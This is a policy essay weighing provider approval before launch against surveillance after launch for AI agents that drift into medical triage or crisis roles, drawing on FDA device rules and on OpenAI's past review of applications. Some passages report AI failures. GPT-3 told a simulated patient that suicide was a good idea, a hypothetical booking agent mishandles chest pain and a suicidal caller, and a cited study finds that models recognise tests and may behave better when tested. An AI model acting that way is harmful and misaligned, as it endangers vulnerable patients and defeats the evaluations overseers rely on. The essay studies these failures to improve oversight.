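# Approval before deployment or surveillance after it for AI agents in high-risk roles

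## Model providers, deployers and the two ways of controlling a risky use

A general-purpose AI agent is software that can hold open-ended conversations and take actions with tools such as a calendar, a telephone line or a database, and that was not built for one particular task. Businesses and hospitals use such agents to answer customers, fill in forms and arrange appointments. Because the agents are flexible, they can also end up doing work where a mistake could injure someone, such as judging how urgently a patient needs care or replying to a person who is thinking of suicide. Repurposing is the use of an agent in a role that nobody designed, tested or approved it for, whether or not an organisation chose that role.

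There are two main proposals for controlling a risky use of an AI agent. One is that the company supplying the underlying AI model should approve each risky deployment before it starts. The other is to let deployments start and watch them for failures. Medicine is a good place to compare the two because US regulators have for decades both reviewed medical devices before sale and collected reports of harm afterwards, and the results are on record.

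### The parties

The model provider develops an AI model and supplies access to it, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work in a particular role. The user is whoever talks to the agent. The regulator is the public authority with legal power over the product, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices in the United States.

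Often another company buys access to a model, builds a scheduling product on it and sells the product to clinics. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for one of the agency's advisory committees, distinguishes the developers of foundation models (models that many applications can share) from application developers, which are usually different companies. Developers do not generally intend a foundation model as a medical device, but a product built on it may well be one.

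This arrangement divides the knowledge needed for a safety decision among different parties. The model provider knows how it trained the model but has no particular reason to know what a clinic's callers talk about. The clinic knows its callers, but the FDA warned that even a specialist device maker may struggle to get details of the model's training and data. The model is also different from the agent that answers the phone. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) distinguish a foundation model, which supplies language and reasoning, from an agent, which combines those abilities with a goal, tools, memory and corrections along the way. They gathered 557 studies of medical agents, and most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small panels of experts. They excluded general-purpose agents without a substantive medical application, so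 even this thin evidence mostly doesn't cover agents that end up being used in medicine unintentionally.

Here "model provider" always means the company behind the model, but "provider" alone has other meanings. In American health care it means a doctor or a hospital, and the FDA's own paper uses it that way. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its online edition of the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The maker of the scheduling product is therefore a provider in EU law, although it trained no model. Under the Commission's *Article 25*, a clinic can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose so that it counts as high-risk.

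### Three routes to a role nobody tested

A general model most visibly enters a high-risk use when a deployer chooses to put it there. A company might build a health product on the model, perhaps a symptom checker or a chatbot for people with depression. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, explains that under the Act a system designed for a use that is not high-risk moves into a higher risk tier when someone puts it to a high-risk use. The product has a launch date and the company has a contract with the model provider, so there is something to approve or refuse.

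Users can also put a chatbot in a high-risk role that nobody deployed it for. Someone might tell a consumer chatbot that they want to die, although nobody launched it as a crisis service and it may have been on the market for years. The model provider is often the deployer as well, so it would be approving its own product for every subject a user might raise. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" nearly fits, although "misuse" is a harsh word for asking for help. The term covers use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour.

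In the remaining route, an agent deployed for a modest job encounters a high-risk one while doing it. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to book appointments by phone. The agent can see the calendar, offer slots and send confirmations, and the clinic has tested it on ordinary calls, such as changing a date or asking for a particular doctor. A man calls and asks for an appointment this week because his chest has felt tight since breakfast and his arm aches. The agent offers him a slot in two days, and he takes it. Every part of the software worked, but a man who may be having a heart attack has been under-triaged, meaning his case was rated as less urgent than it is. That afternoon, a woman calls to cancel her next three appointments. When the agent offers new dates, she says there is no point because she won't be alive. The agent cancels the appointments and says goodbye without responding to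 what she said.

The clinic never decided that its agent would do triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, but the agent probably can't avoid it. Offering the man a slot treats his call as routine. Telling him to ring an emergency number treats it as an emergency, and doing so for everyone who mentions their chest, including a teenager with a bruised rib, is over-triage. If the agent declines to discuss symptoms, callers have to judge the urgency alone. Handing the call to a receptionist is probably the best answer, but the agent would still be doing triage when it chose which calls to hand over.

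US law starts from the job the clinic meant the agent to do. Congress excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software makers, quotes the statute, which specifically mentions appointment schedules. The FDA also gives apps that list emergency hotlines as an example of software that is not a device. An agent that books the man for Thursday and reads the woman a hotline number therefore appears to count as office software. But the FDA does intend to oversee software that gives patients their own diagnosis or treatment recommendations. How a regulator should treat an agent that moves from office tasks to this kind of advice during a call is a separate legal question.

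### Who decides, and when

Provider approval means a model provider's decision, made before launch, on whether a specific agent, with its tools and instructions, may be deployed in a specific role. Testing a new model before releasing it is not provider approval in this sense, because the company has not looked at the role. Publishing rules on use and leaving deployers to apply them is not provider approval either.

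Published terms are mostly rules of this kind. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* barred developers from using the service in clinical practice, to give medical advice, or in any way that needs clearance from a medical device regulator. The terms also included a limited form of provider approval, since applications with loosened safety settings might need Google's review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for uses that carry a higher risk of harm to individuals, and a team at the company monitors use to enforce the policy. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* gives human oversight and disclosure of the AI as examples of these requirements, and limits them to outputs that reach consumers, which excludes dealings between businesses. A clinic could read Google's ban, conclude in good faith that its booking agent gives no medical advice, and deploy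 it.

Surveillance means the systematic collection and review of evidence about how a system performs once in use. A clinic that records every call but never listens to the recordings has no surveillance. Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a report for the US Congress, distinguishes passive from active surveillance. Passive surveillance relies on people to report harm. In active surveillance, someone looks for evidence of harm, for instance by searching the health records of millions of patients. At the clinic, a complaints line would be passive, and a nurse who reads every transcript in which a caller mentions a symptom would be active. The difference matters for the man with chest pain, who may be unable to complain. Surveillance also protects people only if someone can act on what it finds, by changing the agent, narrowing its job or switching it off.

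Whether a company or a regulator decides is a separate question from whether the decision comes before or after launch, though arguments on this subject tend to treat them as one. Together, the two questions give four combinations.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A company decides** | Provider approval: the model provider examines the booking agent and allows or refuses it | Company surveillance: the model provider or the clinic reviews calls, then changes, restricts or shuts off the agent |
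| **A regulator decides** | Premarket authorization: the FDA permits or refuses the sale of a medical device | Regulatory surveillance: the FDA collects reports of harm, orders studies and presses for recalls |

A government can use several of these at once, and the FDA considered one such combination for AI in a 2026 discussion paper. The history of medical devices, however, belongs almost entirely to the bottom row. It is better evidence about when to decide than about whether a model provider should be the one deciding, because providers have different incentives and information from the FDA. A provider earns money from a deployment, while the FDA earns nothing when a device goes on sale. This gives the provider a reason to approve uses, but the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity gives it a reason to forbid a whole field, as Google's terms did. A provider can also know things about its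 model, and about failures at other deployers, that the FDA would have to ask for.

### How the United States regulates medical devices

The FDA's system begins with a product's intended use, meaning its general purpose or function. The FDA looks for the objective intent of those legally responsible for the labelling, which it can infer from their statements, the product's design or how they distribute it. If the intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease, the product is generally a device. Software can qualify without being attached to a physical instrument, in which case it is called software as a medical device.

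The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Sarata's examples are an elastic bandage for class I, a stethoscope for class II and a silicone breast implant for class III. According to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, most class I devices need no review before sale, most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, and most class III devices need premarket approval.

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Premarket approval is more demanding and requires clinical data to support the maker's claims. De Novo classification exists because the law automatically puts any new type of device into class III, however mild its risks. A maker can ask the FDA to move a novel device of low or moderate risk into class I or II, and if the FDA agrees, that device can serve as a predicate for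 later ones. Much novel software has reached the market this way.

How much a 510(k) clearance establishes is disputed. Sreekumar and Horton write in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare* that the US Supreme Court held, in a 1996 case against the device maker Medtronic, that devices on this path had to establish only similarity, not safety. The FDA says that safety and effectiveness underlie its review on every path. Few generative AI devices may qualify for the easier path anyway. The agency expects that a device using generative AI will often raise different questions of safety, even if it has the same intended use as an older product, and those questions make it hard to call the two equivalent.

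None of these reviews can guarantee that a device is safe, so further duties apply after sale. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days when the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer. If they know who made the device, they report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices are exempt, and reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians and patients.

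The reports go into a public database, MAUDE. The FDA warns against using it to work out how often a device fails, because it records problems but not how many times a device worked. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on all its products, which it planned to have replace MAUDE in May. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE. The new system changes how the agency publishes reports but not the duty to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's note to companies.

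When a device on the market violates the law or may cause harm, the usual remedy is a recall, which can mean correcting or removing the product. Manufacturers carry out nearly all recalls voluntarily after negotiating with the FDA, but the agency can order one if there is a reasonable probability of death or serious harm. The FDA can also order studies of devices already on sale. It requires some as a condition of premarket approval. It can order others, called 522 studies after a section of the statute, at any time for certain class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would likely have serious health consequences.

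If the booking agent is office software, none of this applies to it. The agent has no risk class or predicate, and nobody has to report the case of the man who waited until Thursday.

### Four questions to ask of a failure

The same four questions apply to every failure, whether of a device or of an agent:

1. Who could have stopped the deployment?
2. What test would have shown the problem?
3. Who found it?
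4. How long did that take, and how many people had been exposed by then?

To stop a deployment, someone needs both the power to refuse it and an opportunity to do so. The clinic's manager had both, but the model provider had the opportunity only if someone told it about the agent. "Exposed" refers to everyone who used the system in the risky role while the fault was present, whether or not they were harmed.

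Some invented figures show how much the chance of finding a fault can vary with the method and the scale of use. Suppose the booking agent takes 200 calls a day, one caller in 500 describes a possible heart problem, and the agent gives one in ten of those callers an ordinary appointment. Each month, about 12 callers describe a possible heart problem and roughly one gets a bad booking. A tester who stages 50 chest-pain calls before launch has a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, with no patient exposed, but the tester has to think of staging such calls. A supervisor who reads 100 random transcripts a month out of 6,000 has about a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a bad booking, and would need about four years on average. A nurse who searches the transcripts for chest pain and reads all 12 has about a 70 per cent chance in the first month. If a thousand clinics run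 the same agent, about 40 callers a day with a possible heart problem get an ordinary appointment, and anyone who can search all the clinics' calls could find the fault on the first day.

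## The case for approval by the model provider before deployment

Provider approval could make staged chest-pain calls, or some test like them, a condition of launching the booking agent. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Some of the harms that an agent can cause in a high-risk role are permanent.
2. The people exposed to those harms often can't tell a bad answer from a good one.
3. The model provider can withhold access, and it knows its model's weaknesses better than the deployer does.
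4. Refusing a deployment costs less before launch than after it.
5. So the model provider should examine each high-risk deployment before launch, and allow or refuse it.

Most people who argue for approving AI in advance want a government agency to do it. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain complex and dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe and effective for their intended use. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of such a regime for frontier AI (the most capable models) once governments have taken some preparatory steps. The White House considered the idea in spring 2026 and dropped it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026)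 points out.

These writers' reasons for deciding before launch apply just as well when a company decides, but their reasons for trusting an agency, such as its independence and legal powers, mostly don't.

### Permanent harms and answers that patients can't check

Tutt's main evidence is the history of drug regulation. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer mixed a foul-tasting antibacterial with a sweet liquid, diethylene glycol, so that children would swallow it. The company did not test the mixture for toxicity, although the FDA already knew the liquid was poisonous. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, before the agency could track down the remaining bottles. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale.

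The other case is thalidomide, a sedative whose American maker applied for approval to sell it in 1960. The FDA held up the application for a year because the maker's claims did not match even cursory animal trials. During that year, doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It disabled thousands of children worldwide but only a handful in the United States, where the law let doctors give out unapproved drugs as long as they called it an experiment. The delay saved many American children, but the evidence of birth defects came from patients who had already taken the drug, not from the FDA's review of the application.

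The harm from a suicide, or from a heart attack left untreated for two days, cannot be undone. Tutt adds that an algorithm may make grievous errors with low probability, so lawsuits and lost reputation would correct it too slowly. That is a good reason not to rely on the courts, but rare errors are also hard to find before launch. If an agent mishandles one chest-pain call in 10,000, a tester who stages 50 such calls has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the error. Approval in advance works best against faults that are severe and fairly common in the risky situation.

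Tutt also argues that buyers can judge most products for themselves, but that opaque and complex ones benefit more from expert evaluation. Patients are an extreme case. A man who asks whether his chest pain can wait doesn't know the answer, so he can't tell if the reply is wrong. Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to evaluate a reply at all.

### Why the model provider

The model provider can, without anyone's permission, stop a deployment by refusing access. It loses this power if it lets anyone download the model. OpenAI (2020) offered its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use them, rather than publishing them. One reason it gave was that it could adjust access if an application proved harmful.

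The model provider also sees what goes wrong for many customers, while a clinic sees only its own calls. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often for purposes it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam promoting dubious medical products. Such a company is more likely than a clinic manager to think of testing an agent with a staged call about chest pain. But OpenAI learned these things by watching deployments, so a provider's advantage as a judge depends partly on having allowed earlier applications to go ahead.

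The provider lacks knowledge of the clinic. Drug regulators have a similar problem, and they solve it by making the applicant supply the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes "approval gates" at which the developer must demonstrate safety and efficacy. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites an argument by Amy Kapczynski that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A model provider could ask the clinic what its callers talk about, how the agent handled staged emergencies, and who answers when it hands over a call. The clinic would then have to do tests that it might otherwise skip. However, a model provider has only the powers its contract gives it, whereas the FDA has statutory powers to see trial results and patient data.

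A harder objection is that the provider has a financial interest in the decision. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that even a public agency could slide into "check-box certification" or come under the influence of the companies it oversees. A model provider is itself one of those companies, and it earns money from the deployments it approves. If it also sells its own health products, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Healthcare, some applicants will be its competitors. It could therefore be too lenient with most applicants and too strict with its competitors. Fear of lawsuits does not guarantee a careful review either, because the provider can protect itself with terms that make the deployer responsible, which costs much less than examining the deployment.

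### What a refusal costs

A simple model shows when reviewing an agent first is better than launching it and watching. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is dangerous in its role. Each month a safe agent does an amount of good *b*, and a dangerous one does an amount of harm *h*. Without a review, surveillance finds the danger after *T* months, so the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. A perfect review that takes *d* months prevents this harm, but it delays the safe agents, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b* × *d*. Review is therefore better when

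*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *d*.

Suppose one agent in 20 is dangerous, surveillance takes six months to detect it, and a review takes two weeks. A review that catches every dangerous agent is then worthwhile if the harm a dangerous agent does in a month is more than about 1.6 times the good a safe agent does. If the review catches only one dangerous agent in five, the ratio has to be above about 8. If surveillance takes only a week, the ratio has to be above about 40 even for a perfect review. The case for approval therefore depends heavily on how slow surveillance is and how good the review is.

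The model doesn't account for safe agents that a reviewer wrongly refuses. Marchand, in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, warns that officials could deny AI services that would save countless patients' lives, on a hunch that the services might later give harmful information. A database of injuries would never include these patients. Wrongly refusing an agent does the most harm where nothing else is available, for instance at a surgery where nobody answers the phone at night.

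Stopping an agent that is already running creates further problems. The clinic may have moved its receptionist to other work, some patients will have come to rely on the agent, and the company that built it will have spent its money. Developers raised this last point in *New Open AI App Review Process*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, where one was wary of spending months on an application only to discover after release that it broke the rules. These problems give whoever reviews an agent after launch a reason to leave it running despite doubts about it.

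### OpenAI's review of applications, 2020 to 2023

OpenAI ran a version of provider approval for about two years. It opened its API to selected customers in June 2020, and by September applications had to pass a "production review" before going live. OpenAI asked whether it currently supported the use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. It gave open-endedness a lot of weight, and worried more about an application that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt than about one that kept to a topic, limited the length of its output or had a person check it.

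An OpenAI request form gave reviewers a description of the applicant's use in no more than five lines, an estimate of usage, and a list of safeguards such as content filters, human review and monitoring. Applicants also recorded a video of the application, at most two minutes per feature, that had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI would typically answer within two working days with an approval, a request for more information or "in some cases a turndown".

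The video was a good idea because it made developers show what happened when a user did something unexpected. But the applicant chose the inputs, so a dishonest one could have picked an easy case and lied about the rest. Even an honest clinic that described its booking agent accurately might have shown it only declining to discuss football. Nobody would then have learned how the agent responded to a patient who reported chest pain unless the reviewer thought to ask.

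A review is useful even when a declaration is false, because the provider can enforce what was declared. Tutt imagined an agency approving a driving algorithm for highway use only, with penalties for using it elsewhere. A model provider could do something similar by comparing an application's traffic with its stated purpose and cutting off access if they didn't match.

OpenAI (2021) kept its review during the first big expansion of the service. In November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were already using its models, it dropped its waiting list but still reviewed applications before they went live. In June 2022 it published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022) jointly with two other model developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The document lists approval of applications before production access as one way to enforce rules on use, alongside measures such as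 rate limits, content filters and monitoring.

Within five months OpenAI had abandoned the practice. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that from 25 October 2022 developers still submitted their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, provided they complied with the policies. On 9 November the company stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods. OpenAI therefore no longer routinely learned what each application was for, and so lost the declared purpose it could have compared with actual use.

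OpenAI publicly announced the end of pre-launch review on 1 March 2023, when it released an API for the model behind ChatGPT. According to the changelog, the review had ended the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the removal, "unlocked by improving our automated monitoring", among changes that followed customer feedback. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reported another justification from the company, that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". It also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that one of the company's biggest concerns had been how to become "super friendly to developers".

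### What a high approval rate shows

The statement that OpenAI approved nearly everything doesn't show on its own that the review was pointless. If 20 of 1,000 applications are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those 20 has the same 98 per cent approval rate as a reviewer who refuses 20 harmless applications and approves every dangerous one.

The review could also have deterred some developers from applying, because OpenAI published guidelines that listed disallowed uses. Others may have added safeguards to win approval. Judging the review's effect would require knowing what OpenAI refused and why, and whether approved applications caused fewer problems than those launched after the review ended. OpenAI's explanations to developers and the press did not include this information.

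Some evidence suggests that parts of the review focused on the wrong risk. OpenAI had limited the length of generated text because it feared long misleading articles, and the form asked applicants about these limits. A later pilot study found that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts spreading misleading content were the greater danger. The reviewers' questions were sensible but based on a guess, and only observing real use showed that the guess was poor.

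The number of applications probably played a part as well, since developers on the forum remembered long delays. The staff needed depends heavily on what a review involves, as some invented figures show. If 10,000 applications arrive in a year and each takes an hour, six full-time reviewers can handle them. If each needs two weeks of testing, the company needs about 450. Tutt proposes sorting algorithms by risk so that the vast majority escape scrutiny. If one application in 50 is for a high-risk role, nine testers could examine all of those for two weeks each, which a large AI company can afford. But somebody has to sort the applications based on the applicants' descriptions, and an appointment-booking agent would be classed as low-risk.

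### Two health experiments from the same period

In 2020 the French health technology company Nabla tried GPT-3 on a range of medical jobs. *Doctor GPT-3*, the account of the trial by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, notes that OpenAI's guidelines classed diagnosis as an "unsupported use", but they tested it anyway. In the first tests, on office work, the model seemed able to book appointments, but it offered 7 pm a few messages after a patient mentioned a 6 pm constraint. Given a table of insurance charges, it found the charge for an X-ray but could not add up the charges for several examinations. In a mental-health conversation, it told a simulated patient that suicide was a good idea. It also missed a blood clot in the lungs, and when assessing a feverish girl, it ignored the fever and mentioned a rash she didn't have.

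GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these errors are weak evidence of what current models can do. The trial is more useful as an example of testing before launch. A small team that included a doctor found a potentially fatal reply by staging conversations, and no patient saw it.

OpenAI does not appear to have reviewed Nabla's trial. Its review covered applications about to go live, and Nabla's chatbot was built for mock scenarios and never intended for production, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Nabla's own account doesn't mention a review either. Nabla, the would-be deployer, found the faults itself, perhaps helped by guidelines on where to expect them. The trial supports testing in the specific role before launch, but it doesn't show that the model provider has to do the testing or make the decision.

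In October 2022, Koko, an online service where people ask one another for emotional support, let users draft replies with a bot based on GPT-3. Users could edit, send or reject the drafts. About 4,000 people took part and sent some 30,000 AI-assisted messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that users rated these messages higher than purely human ones and that response times halved. The company stopped after a few days because the exchanges "felt kind of sterile". Gizmodo reported no injuries, but the experiment drew heavy criticism, partly because no ethics board had approved it.

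It is unknown whether OpenAI reviewed Koko's new feature. Gizmodo dates it only to October 2022 and doesn't mention a review. Before October 25, OpenAI's rules required approval before an application went live. From that date, Koko could have submitted the form and started at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* named Koko among the firms that piloted the API before its launch in 2020, and OpenAI could also have approved an earlier Koko application that covered the new feature.

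A reviewer who followed OpenAI's published questions would probably still have approved the deployment, because a person checked every message before sending it, the service kept to one kind of conversation, and each AI-assisted message was labeled as such. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, criticized the service on other grounds, telling Gizmodo that people seeking this kind of support are vulnerable, that the peers who help them lack training, and that the services are essentially untested. Ethics boards ask about consent and risk to participants, but OpenAI's questions were mainly about misuse. A provider that wanted to approve health deployments would therefore need different questions, and clinicians to ask them.

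Nabla and Koko both called their work a test, but Nabla's involved no patients, while Koko's involved thousands of users. A review that exempts experiments would leave the same gap that allowed American doctors to give patients thalidomide.

### What model providers require now

The large model providers now mostly set conditions for health uses and leave deployers to meet them. Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Its current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. The policy covers anyone who uses the company's models to interpret a person's symptoms for triage, diagnose a condition, recommend treatment or set priority on a waiting list. It also counts assessing or treating a mental health condition as medical.

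In all these cases, a qualified person with authority to change the AI's recommendation must meaningfully review it before it reaches the patient or anyone acts on it. The patient must also know that AI helped produce it. In 2025 Anthropic announced an exemption for dealings between businesses, but the listed exclusions no longer include it. They do include general health information, wellness content and business operations that don't involve advice or decisions about a specific individual.

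If deployers followed it, this rule would achieve much of what approval is meant to achieve. A nurse who had to check the booking agent's reply would have stopped the man with chest pain from waiting two days. But the clinic doesn't apply to Anthropic for approval, so nobody outside the clinic asks whether its agent does triage. A manager could easily classify booking as a business operation. A stress-management app could likewise count as wellness content until a user writes that they want to die.

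OpenAI's policy of November 2026 forbids customers from building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids automating high-stakes medical actions without human review. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), banned the "provision" of such advice and named medical advice as an example. The new wording is aimed more clearly at companies that build products and less at individuals who ask ChatGPT about a rash.

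Customers who want to process patient data through OpenAI's API must sign a healthcare addendum. The company therefore learns that some customers work in health, but a signature is not an examination of what their agents do. To be eligible, customers must also use one of two settings, "Zero Data Retention" or "Modified Abuse Monitoring" (OpenAI, 2026). These settings protect patients' privacy but probably leave the company less to inspect afterwards. OpenAI justified dropping its review by pointing to better monitoring, but that monitoring may be weakest in health care.

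| | Rule for medical advice or triage | Does the deployer have to apply? | What the company does approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A qualified person reviews each recommendation first, and the patient knows about the AI | No | Adjusted safeguards for some cybersecurity and life-science users |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A licensed professional takes an appropriate part, and a human reviews high-stakes actions | No, unless it wants an exception | National security and law enforcement uses, services that give others direct access to its models, and exceptions for specific partners |
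| Google's API, April 2025 | The terms ban clinical practice and medical advice | No, because the terms ban the use | Some applications with loosened safety settings |

Google's ban is the strictest rule on paper, but it too relies on deployers to recognise that it applies to them. Deployers may not check the rules until after launch. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *API usage policy*, a developer described an app that acted as an "expert longevity doctor" and was already becoming popular. The developer was looking for a way to charge for it and asked whether OpenAI's rules required a professional to review the messages. Under the 2020 system, the developer and OpenAI would have discussed this before the app had any users.

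The last column of the table weakens the claim that case-by-case approval is impractical. When OpenAI considers an exception, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Any permission it grants covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. This is almost exactly what this section means by provider approval. Anthropic invites users to apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program if its real-time safeguards block their work, and each program has its own eligibility criteria.

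Those programmes attract applicants because the model refuses certain requests by default, which gives a legitimate researcher who is blocked a reason to apply. A clinic has no such reason, because nothing blocks its booking agent when it starts handling chest pain. To get clinics to apply, a model provider would have to make its models refuse to discuss symptoms until it had approved the deployment, which would also cut off the many people who get useful answers about their health from a chatbot.

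## The case for surveillance after deployment

Surveillance would let the clinic launch its booking agent without waiting for approval, and without making the model refuse questions about symptoms in the meantime. The argument for this approach is mostly that testing has limits. Nobody can test every input an open-ended agent might receive, and real callers differ from test cases. The model and the clinic also change after launch, and some failures are so rare that they appear only when many people use the agent. If all this is true, even a careful reviewer will approve some dangerous agents, and someone will have to find them in use. How many people are harmed before that happens depends on the method of surveillance and the kind of failure.

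### What tests before launch miss

Older medical AI usually did one job, so testers knew what to test. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that finds lung cancer on a CT scan but cannot read a mammogram or summarise a conversation. A general-purpose model can attempt thousands of tasks, and the team, most of whom work at Google, call the number of interactions to evaluate "factorially infinite". They recommend concentrating evaluation on important situations, such as a member of the public checking symptoms, and including common kinds of misuse.

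Choosing those situations is hard. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse of the most capable models are still immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it. A tester of the booking agent might well think of chest pain but is less likely to think of the suicidal woman cancelling her appointments.

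Still, nobody tests a product on every possible input, and a sample is enough if it resembles real use. The more serious problem is that test cases often don't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes the usual tests as too narrow, skewed towards difficult prompts and easy for a model to recognise. In the study, a model judged whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It recognised at least 98.9 per cent of test conversations in every group of standard tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. None of these tests was medical, but a staged call that sounds like an exam question could have the same weakness.

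Deployment can also differ from testing in language. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compares medical answers in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six models answered competently in English, but the paper concludes that nobody should rely on models below the frontier for clinical guidance in a language they haven't been evaluated in. The study was small, and the two Hausa speakers who scored its 128 responses had no clinical qualifications. It is also partly an argument for better tests, since a developer who knows that patients will speak Hausa can test in Hausa before launch.

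An agent or its setting can also change after it passes its tests, so its approval may no longer describe how it behaves. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that hospitals may not always know when a provider updates its model. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data and infrastructure among the things that can make medical AI less reliable. Williams and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting the system's instructions in those periods, so changes in what users asked may not be the main cause.

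The remaining problem is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*),

or 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if every query has the same probability.

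Suppose an agent mishandles one emergency call in 2,000, at random. A tester who stages 1,000 calls has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing a failure. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs about 6,000 calls in a row without a failure, because (1 − 1/2,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Staging that many may be feasible if an AI plays the caller, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe tests with simulated users who withhold details until questioned. But simulated callers may not resemble real ones, and someone still has to grade 6,000 calls.

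### How surveillance works

The cheapest method is to repeat the tests. Before launch, the team records the agent's score on a fixed set of cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. It runs the same cases again after every known update and at regular intervals, and investigates any drop. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) suggests reusing the data that a manufacturer prepared for the FDA's review, at intervals that grow longer as a device proves stable. Repeated tests can reveal an unannounced update, but they can't show how the agent copes with callers unlike those in the test set. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same limit in using fixed cases to check an automated grader.

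Clinicians can examine current calls instead. They draw a random sample, including calls that no automated system has flagged, and rate each call independently against written criteria. They then settle disagreements and estimate how often the agent fails. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding any automated verdict from the reviewers, because in one study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. They also recommend a second sample of high-risk cases, which the team has to analyse separately because it would exaggerate the overall failure rate.

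Even with such a sample, a team needs to know whether a worse score reflects a real decline or bad luck. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose answering this with formal hypothesis tests. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Test whether the data have changed since launch. The patients may be older, a disease may be more common in winter, or a new variant may have changed what a symptom implies.
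2. If the data have changed, test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. If *M₀* is the score before launch and *M₁* the score now, the team assumes that *M₀* − *M₁* ≤ τ unless the evidence against this is strong.
3. If performance has fallen, look for the groups of patients most affected, since an average can hide them.

The team chooses in advance what rate of false alarms it will accept, usually 5 per cent. How often it misses a real decline then depends largely on the sample size. Suppose reviewers judge that the booking agent handled 95 per cent of calls correctly before launch and 90 per cent now, and the clinic will tolerate a fall of 2 points. With 100 calls in each sample, a true fall of only 2 points would produce a gap of 5 points or more about one time in five, so the team can't conclude much. With 1,000 calls in each, that would happen about one time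 in 200, and the team should act.

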